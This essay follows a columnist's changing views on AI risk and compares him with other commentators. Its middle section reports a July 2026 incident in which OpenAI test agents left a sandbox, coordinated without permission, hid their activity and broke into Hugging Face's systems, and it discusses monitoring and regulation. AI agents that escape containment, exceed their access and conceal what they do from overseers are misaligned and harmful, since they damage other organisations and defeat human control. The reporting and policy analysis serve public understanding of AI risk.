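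In the interview, which PBS titled "The Case Against AI Doomerism", Tyrangiel complained that the heads of the labs talk about either curing cancer or dooming humanity, and that this makes people tune out. He did not make a case against doomerism. He may be right that people tune out, but that doesn't affect how likely the disaster is.

The essay closes on the premise that the choice "isn't between a world with AI and a world without it". Many people who want a ban would agree. In February, Tyrangiel described a letter demanding a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems smarter than humans, on the ground that nobody can reliably contain them. Its signers included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, eminent academics and former Obama administration officials. The Cleveland Clinic could keep its sepsis software under such a ban. People who sign a letter or oppose a data center are hardly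 crouching. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the word "inevitability" and argues that contesting AI's current path is difficult but necessary.

Tyrangiel's advice works best for people who have something to bargain with. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, told him that her members first wanted AI stopped, which she knew wouldn't happen. She asked them to work out what they wanted from it. Microsoft then agreed to consult workers about AI and to stay neutral if its employees form unions. No other company did so, and Tyrangiel suspected Microsoft was an anomaly. A teacher who gets good lessons out of Khanmigo has no similar leverage over what OpenAI trains next.

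Refusal also stops more than he acknowledged in May. By September he said that politicians who had championed data centers were asking for a pause because voters were furious.

His argument about rival countries is stronger. In February he wrote that it is hard to slow AI without surrendering America's technological lead to China, though he noted that the industry's lobbyists make this point "with religious fervor". This is a good objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China. He came to support such an agreement after the events of July.

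### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. Tyrangiel discussed the incident on 4 September in PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic full episode, 9/4/26* (2026). When the host, Jeffrey Goldberg, asked how worried people should be that AI would go rogue and perhaps decide that humans were superfluous, Tyrangiel said, "We should be very worried."

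His outline was correct. The agents cooperated without permission, sometimes called themselves a collective, and tried to hide what they were doing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 of them joined gradually and that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later.

He got the ending wrong when he told Goldberg that nobody caught the agents and that they disappeared on their own, perhaps because someone at OpenAI had accidentally unplugged the model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion, removed the intruder and went to law enforcement, all before it knew whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility and credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity there. OpenAI's fuller account,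 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out nine days before the interview and describes a security alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI began shutting down the test runs still under way.

Several smaller points also need correcting. Tyrangiel said the agents went undetected for weeks. That is unfair to Hugging Face and, if anything, too generous to OpenAI, because a team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in July didn't grasp what this meant. He also said the agents had clear instructions not to cheat, but outsiders can't confirm that because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI left the instructions out of its report. He traced the trouble to an assignment to find a file that didn't exist. An agent did ask others for a missing file during training in May, but in the July tests nearly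 all the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

Tyrangiel found it most chilling that no agent alerted a human. OpenAI doesn't mention any that did, but it quotes agents that refused to join the break-in because they judged it unethical, and it describes others that tried to stop the transfer of private data. Tyrangiel's term "hive mind" doesn't fit these agents, or the ones that kept getting in each other's way.

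He also said that AI had committed a felony. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A court would have trouble identifying a defendant, but Tyrangiel's narrower point, that a person who did the same would be committing a felony, is reasonable.

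The mistaken ending matters because it makes the agents seem unstoppable, when Hugging Face's defenders did stop them. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That is the company's own assessment, made in hindsight, and on 24 September Fortune reported that more OpenAI agents had been hacking websites, possibly until quite recently. Tyrangiel had good reason to worry, even with the details corrected.

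### Nuclear-style regulation and talks with China

He called the incident "about as clear a warning shot as you can get". OpenAI had already used the phrase "warning shot" and had paused some of its training to improve security. Tyrangiel thought this was the best kind of warning to hope for, since the consequences were small. He wanted governments to act before agents hit a power grid, a hospital or the international banking system. He recalled the Morris worm, one graduate student's program that took out about a tenth of the internet in the 1980s. Within weeks, the government and the people involved had created CERT, a body to oversee cybersecurity.

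Tyrangiel wanted AI to be regulated more like nuclear energy. In the early atomic age, he said, a couple of hundred people in rival countries understood a dangerous technology, and President Eisenhower used his Atoms for Peace speech to propose that governments control it together. He would include China in such talks. He didn't trust voluntary arrangements to work. Anthropic had brought Amazon, Apple and others into a security effort called Project Glasswing, but OpenAI and Meta were not part of it, and he saw no reason for them to join unless a regulator compelled them.

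The comparison suits him, because Eisenhower wanted to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy as well as control the dangerous ones. It is less helpful as a design, because people can copy a trained model as a file, while uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh. OpenAI also expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon. Chips are easier to count, but Tyrangiel didn't return to the chip-tracking idea he had mentioned in 2024, and he didn't say what a regulator should forbid. A month later David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, also drew on the nuclear industry in The Atlantic. He wanted safety layers like a nuclear plant's, according to Digital Journal's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026). A government could require a single company to adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

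Tyrangiel complained that there was "really no federal response, and certainly no international response". Europe did have a law that applied, the EU AI Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act obliges AI companies to report serious incidents, but warns that similar cases could slip through gaps in the duty. In the United States, Nolan (2026) found technology leaders split over who should regulate advanced AI in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*. Fortune reported that the biggest AI companies promised at the White House on 1 October to police themselves, the voluntary approach Tyrangiel had just called inadequate.

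### What changed between May and September

Tyrangiel still made the case for using AI. In the September interview he repeated the sepsis story, praised software that finds heart disease in a cheap routine test, and said the country would need more computing power. He didn't ask for a pause, but he did call for regulation, as he had before. "What are we waiting for?" he asked Goldberg, as he had asked Isaacson in March 2024 when talking about privacy and faked images.

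He revised his view of the danger. In May he treated the labs' apocalyptic talk as a reason people stop listening. In September he said their comparison of AI with nuclear power is "often mocked, but I think it's real". His remedy also changed. Doctors and teachers could not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment by using AI thoughtfully, and for this problem he looked to governments.

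When Goldberg asked about the end of humanity, Tyrangiel talked about bioterrorism and risks to power grids, hospitals and banks. Those are catastrophic risks, and he did not estimate the existential risk. The interview appears to be his latest public statement on the subject as of early December 2026.

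## How he compares with other columnists

The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed other commentators too. Ezra Klein of The New York Times called his podcast episode of 18 August 2026 *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control*, more than two weeks before Tyrangiel told PBS viewers to be very worried. Klein's guest was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who took part in the attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. In an exchange that Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments*, Klein marveled that agents could post hundreds of thousands of messages to each other without once asking the people at the lab whether they wanted this. Tyrangiel also singled out the agents' failure to ask.

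Earlier in the year they had agreed less. Parmy Olson and Kevin Roose are also useful comparisons. Olson covers technology for Bloomberg Opinion and wrote a book about the race between the AI labs. Roose, a columnist at the Times since 2017, announced in June 2026 that he would leave in August to start a media company about AI (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). AI was changing as all of them wrote, so the dates of their columns matter.

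| | Tyrangiel | Olson | Klein | Roose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large a change, and how soon? | "Boundless eventually" (Feb 2026), by small steps at first (May 2026) | Real but gradual (Feb 2026) | Fundamental and already under way (Dec 2025), but probably no mass joblessness (May 2026) | A lab will probably claim human-level AI in 2026 or 2027 (March 2025) |
| Extinction or loss of control? | Very worried about loss of control (Sept 2026) | Extinction talk is a distraction (June 2023) | Possible, but start with nearer harms (Dec 2025); AI "already out of control" (Aug 2026) | Too early to say whether the outcome will be good or terrible (March 2025) |
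| Lab leaders' words? | Mostly marketing, but he took the job warnings seriously (Feb 2026) | Marketing (2023 to 2026) | Sincere, but bent by competition (Dec 2025) | Evidence, because independent experts agree (March 2025) |
| What should governments do? | Regulate AI like nuclear energy and talk to China (Sept 2026) | Force the companies to be transparent (June 2023) | Test models and protect children (Dec 2025); build a public model (May 2026) | Start preparing now (March 2025) |

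### How large a change, and how soon

Roose made the boldest forecast. In March 2025 he expected at least one company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. He predicted only the claim, which a company can make at any time, and he expected people to argue about whether the system was "real" AGI. He based his forecast partly on test results, reported in the Oman Observer's reprint, *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. An ordinary OpenAI model had scored 9 percent on a set of very hard competition math problems. A model the company released several months later, which took an extra step to reason before answering, scored 74 percent.

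Tyrangiel can sound much the same. In February 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote the book *Abundance* with Klein, interviewed him on the podcast *Plain English* about his cover story on jobs. Thompson admired the story, but he started by asking how sure Tyrangiel was that the people who think AI is "basically vaporware" were wrong.

Tyrangiel said that some people expect a deity and others see a parlor trick, and added, "I'm not in between." He called the technology dazzling and "essentially boundless eventually". He was talking about how powerful AI will become, and on that question he is close to the accelerationists, although he made his name by joining neither camp. He is undecided about whether AI will do good, since he also told Thompson that misuse was very likely.

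Tyrangiel never quite answered Thompson, at least in the condensed version that The Ringer published. He said people distrust AI because they had just come through a pandemic, social media had exploited them for 15 years, and the labs need so much money that they talk about little else. That may well describe his neighbors in the East Village, but it doesn't address whether the distrust is justified. Roose had offered test scores. Tyrangiel had a book full of cases coming out in May, but he mentioned it only as an attempt to get away from the marketing.

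Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the Times, was also impatient with the doubters that winter. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, he complained of a progressive dismissiveness "increasingly detached from how fast the tech is moving".

Olson gave the doubters a more careful case within a week of Thompson's interview. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, was responding to a post by the investor Matt Shumer, which predicted the rapid end of many professional jobs and drew more than 80 million views. It ran to 4,783 words, and she found no hard data in any of them. She preferred statistics. National productivity was up only slightly, the Yale Budget Lab had found no discernible disruption to the wider labor market, and in a randomized trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools. She thinks AI is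 useful, but that its impact will be "uneven, gradual and impossible to predict". (If it is impossible to predict, she can't know that it will be gradual.)

Olson's preference for evidence over testimony works well for judging the present, but the evidence arrives late. METR's trial tested tools from early 2025, a year older than the ones that had excited Shumer. Figures for the whole labor market can also stay flat while young workers in a few occupations do worse, as the Stanford payroll study in Tyrangiel's cover story suggested. And Olson has underestimated AI before. In January 2025 she expected AI agents to specialize in repetitive chores, according to the summary on NDTV's *Parmy Olson* page, but eighteen months later OpenAI's agents improvised a break-in.

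On layoffs, though, her evidence supports his. She cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many of whom had cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2 percent because of AI they were using. Tyrangiel had heard much the same from Reid Hoffman.

Klein became less worried about AI and jobs just as Tyrangiel became more worried. In December 2025 he told the podcast *The Last Invention* that some job loss was coming and that he found the arguments against it unconvincing, since companies want AI precisely to replace people (transcript in StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025)). By early May 2026 Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, was skeptical of mass unemployment for two main reasons. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that when one thing becomes plentiful something else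 becomes scarce, and that richer people spend more on services in which the human element matters. Home espresso machines are everywhere, yet there are more baristas than ever. Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor, points to the electronic spreadsheet, which appeared in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants still quadrupled over the next 40 years because cheap calculation created more demand for financial advice.

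The spreadsheet is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because it took over the arithmetic and left the judgement to the accountant, whereas Klein himself had said in December that AI imitates the way people think and work. Forty years was also plenty of time to adjust to spreadsheets, and Tyrangiel worries that people will have less time to adjust to AI.

### What a lab leader's warning is worth

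Roose thought it telling that the people closest to AI were the most worried. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Facebook was warning that their product could cause chaos. He conceded that AI executives might exaggerate for profit, so he looked for people with less to gain and found Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, saying similar things. This is a better way to handle a possibly self-interested claim than Tyrangiel's habit of explaining the motive and moving on.

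Olson has been arguing the opposite since June 2023. *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* gave two reasons why talk of extinction suits the labs. It makes their products sound powerful enough to transform a business by next quarter. It also distracts from duller matters that could cost the companies money, such as a European law that would make OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material used to train ChatGPT. Olson recalled that the founders of DeepMind spoke openly about the existential threat when they first asked venture capitalists for funding, and got it. That story is weaker evidence than she suggests, because founders who sincerely believed in the threat would have said the same.

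She updated her argument as the labs' warnings changed. In April, Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* and observed that the labs now preferred to talk about lost jobs. By June they had stopped doing that too, as she recounts in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*. Dario Amodei was saying that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time, and Altman had admitted to being "pretty wrong" about the economic impact. Both men's companies were preparing to go public, and Olson inferred that they had a new audience, which included pension funds nervous about regulation.

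In his February cover story, Tyrangiel had already noted that other chief executives were going quiet about jobs, and he compared their silence to a shark's fin that breaks the water and then disappears. So an executive's warning is read as a sales pitch, reassurance as a sales pitch to somebody else, and silence as ominous. Each reading is plausible on its own, but together they mean that nothing an executive says could count as evidence to the contrary. Olson, at least, can also draw on the statistics.

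In 2023 she had asked why anyone who saw even a tiny chance that the technology would wipe out civilization would build it. Klein offered an answer in December 2025. He believes that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind care deeply about safety but have persuaded themselves of what their investors need them to believe, that the safest course is to build it first. Alignment is the task of making AI pursue what people want, and Klein said that "the alignment problem is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations." His account explains the labs' behavior better than pure cynicism does, and it fits Tyrangiel's later distrust of voluntary arrangements.

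### Extinction and nearer dangers

Klein took the risk of extinction seriously in December 2025 but didn't want to organize policy around it. He doubted a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes humanity almost overnight, because there is "way too much friction in the world". He thought it much more likely that people would lose control slowly, handing over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until in a few decades or less they no longer understood the systems that run large parts of society. He had just asked ChatGPT how to tidy his desk, and people who use AI for such everyday tasks find it hard to believe that it could kill them.

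He proposed starting with something easier. If a society can't even set limits on artificial companions for seven-year-olds, he said, it won't work out a policy on extinction, just as nobody starts at the gym by trying for a world-record deadlift. But the more serious risks may arrive before the easier problems are solved. OpenAI's agents got loose seven months later, in July, and age checks on chatbots would have done nothing to contain them. However, he also wanted outside testing and a clear view of what goes on inside the labs, which would have been useful then.

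Hugging Face's defenders stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't refute Tyrangiel's doubts about fast takeoff, but it did change his tone. The notes to the August episode begin, "We are living in the world we were warned about." In October, he presented a calmer view in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), for which he interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a guide. Tyrangiel also draws on history, but the precedent he chooses is nuclear energy.

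The idea that frightening talk about AI is only marketing became harder to defend in July, because a company gains little from admitting that its agents hacked another firm. Olson's remedy, transparency, held up better than her diagnosis. She had written in 2023 that nobody could expect to control AI systems that weren't transparent, and three years later OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

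### What they ask of governments and readers

Megan McArdle of The Washington Post had been giving similar advice for a year when Tyrangiel told readers in May 2026 to stop crouching and start using AI. In May 2025 she wrote that anyone whose job involves "words, data or ideas" should become an "AI prepper", according to Falls Church Independent's *Column by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That meant keeping an open mind and learning what the technology can do. The Argument's *Yeah, this is going to suck* describes how she has chatbots produce objections to her columns and check facts, and how she tells other journalists to treat a chatbot as part intern, part first-pass editor. Her advice is meant to prepare people for disruption at work. Tyrangiel hopes his readers will also influence what AI is for, which asks much more of an individual.

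Roose advised institutions to build better defenses against hacking, modernize energy infrastructure, approve AI-designed drugs faster and adopt rules against the most serious harms. He pointed out that all of this makes sense with or without AGI, which makes it easy to support. But it is an odd program for someone who thought human-level AI might be a year away, because none of it would be finished by then.

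Klein comes closest to sharing Tyrangiel's interest in public services, and he goes further. In a column of 31 May 2026, less than three weeks after *AI for Good* came out, he complained that the policy debate had "focused on preventing harms to the public" and had neglected what AI could do for it. Tyrangiel had made the same complaint about President Biden in 2024. According to a summary by the chatbot Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein's proposals include a powerful AI model under public control, cheap computing power for universities and agencies, and new public datasets. The dataset proposal draws on AI's success at predicting protein shapes, which depended on a data bank the government had funded since the 1970s.

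Tyrangiel admires Operation Warp Speed for its dashboard, while Klein admires it for its guaranteed market, in which the government promises to buy a solution if somebody produces one. A guaranteed market has more to offer hospitals and schools that can't afford to experiment. A public AI model would also give AI tutors like Khanmigo an alternative to OpenAI's.

Klein is warier than Tyrangiel about what a government might do with AI. His column *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, from around March 2026, discussed a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon that ruled out mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later found these limits intolerable and insisted on "any lawful use". When talks collapsed, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Klein replied that the administration often breaks the law, and that existing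 law never anticipated software that could assemble a picture of anyone's life from data on open sale. He wanted Congress to legislate, and suspected that AI has no place in many areas of government. Tyrangiel's 2024 essay proposed remaking the whole government and did not exempt any area.

In June 2026, Olson raised a different problem that bears on Tyrangiel's favorite safeguard, keeping a human in the loop. Drawing on a book by the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor, she describes translators of television subtitles who now correct AI output and truck drivers who supervise self-driving trucks. All of them are humans in the loop, but their work has become lonelier and less creative, so a person's presence in the process isn't enough. Olson's counterexample is Buurtzorg, a Dutch nonprofit whose home nurses work in teams of about a dozen and decide for themselves how to spend their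 time. Costs fell, and patients and staff were happier. The example involves no AI, but it would otherwise fit in *AI for Good*, and it supports Tyrangiel's rule that the people who do the work should decide where the technology goes.

Olson had wanted regulators to make the AI labs more open, and by that summer she was also asking employers to think harder about which tasks they give to AI. Around the same time, Tyrangiel was shifting his focus from users to governments.

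### Whom they listen to

Much of the disagreement comes from the writers' different sources. Roose lived in San Francisco, where every week he met engineers who told him that enormous change was close. Klein interviews researchers and officials and also draws on his own life. He found that AI had often become better than the best human help he could reach at that moment, and he went back to his doctor, therapist and editor with more to discuss. Acquaintances who used many AI agents felt more productive, but he had "not noticed their work improving". Olson reads studies and tracks where the money goes.

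Tyrangiel is the only one of these columnists who based a book on visits to nurses, teachers and tax officials. The others share his distrust of the companies and his belief that the technology is powerful. He adds details about adoption that readers wouldn't find in Roose's test scores or Olson's productivity figures, such as the false alarms that take up a nurse's time or the eighth graders who don't know what to ask a tutor.

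But a reporter in a hospital ward can learn little about what happens inside an AI lab. The nurse sees a finished product with a narrow job, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test that no customer could have observed. Roose's sources were better placed to anticipate that kind of trouble. In March 2025 he reported that the labs were studying whether their models could scheme and deceive, more than a year before Tyrangiel told Goldberg that the comparison with nuclear power was real.
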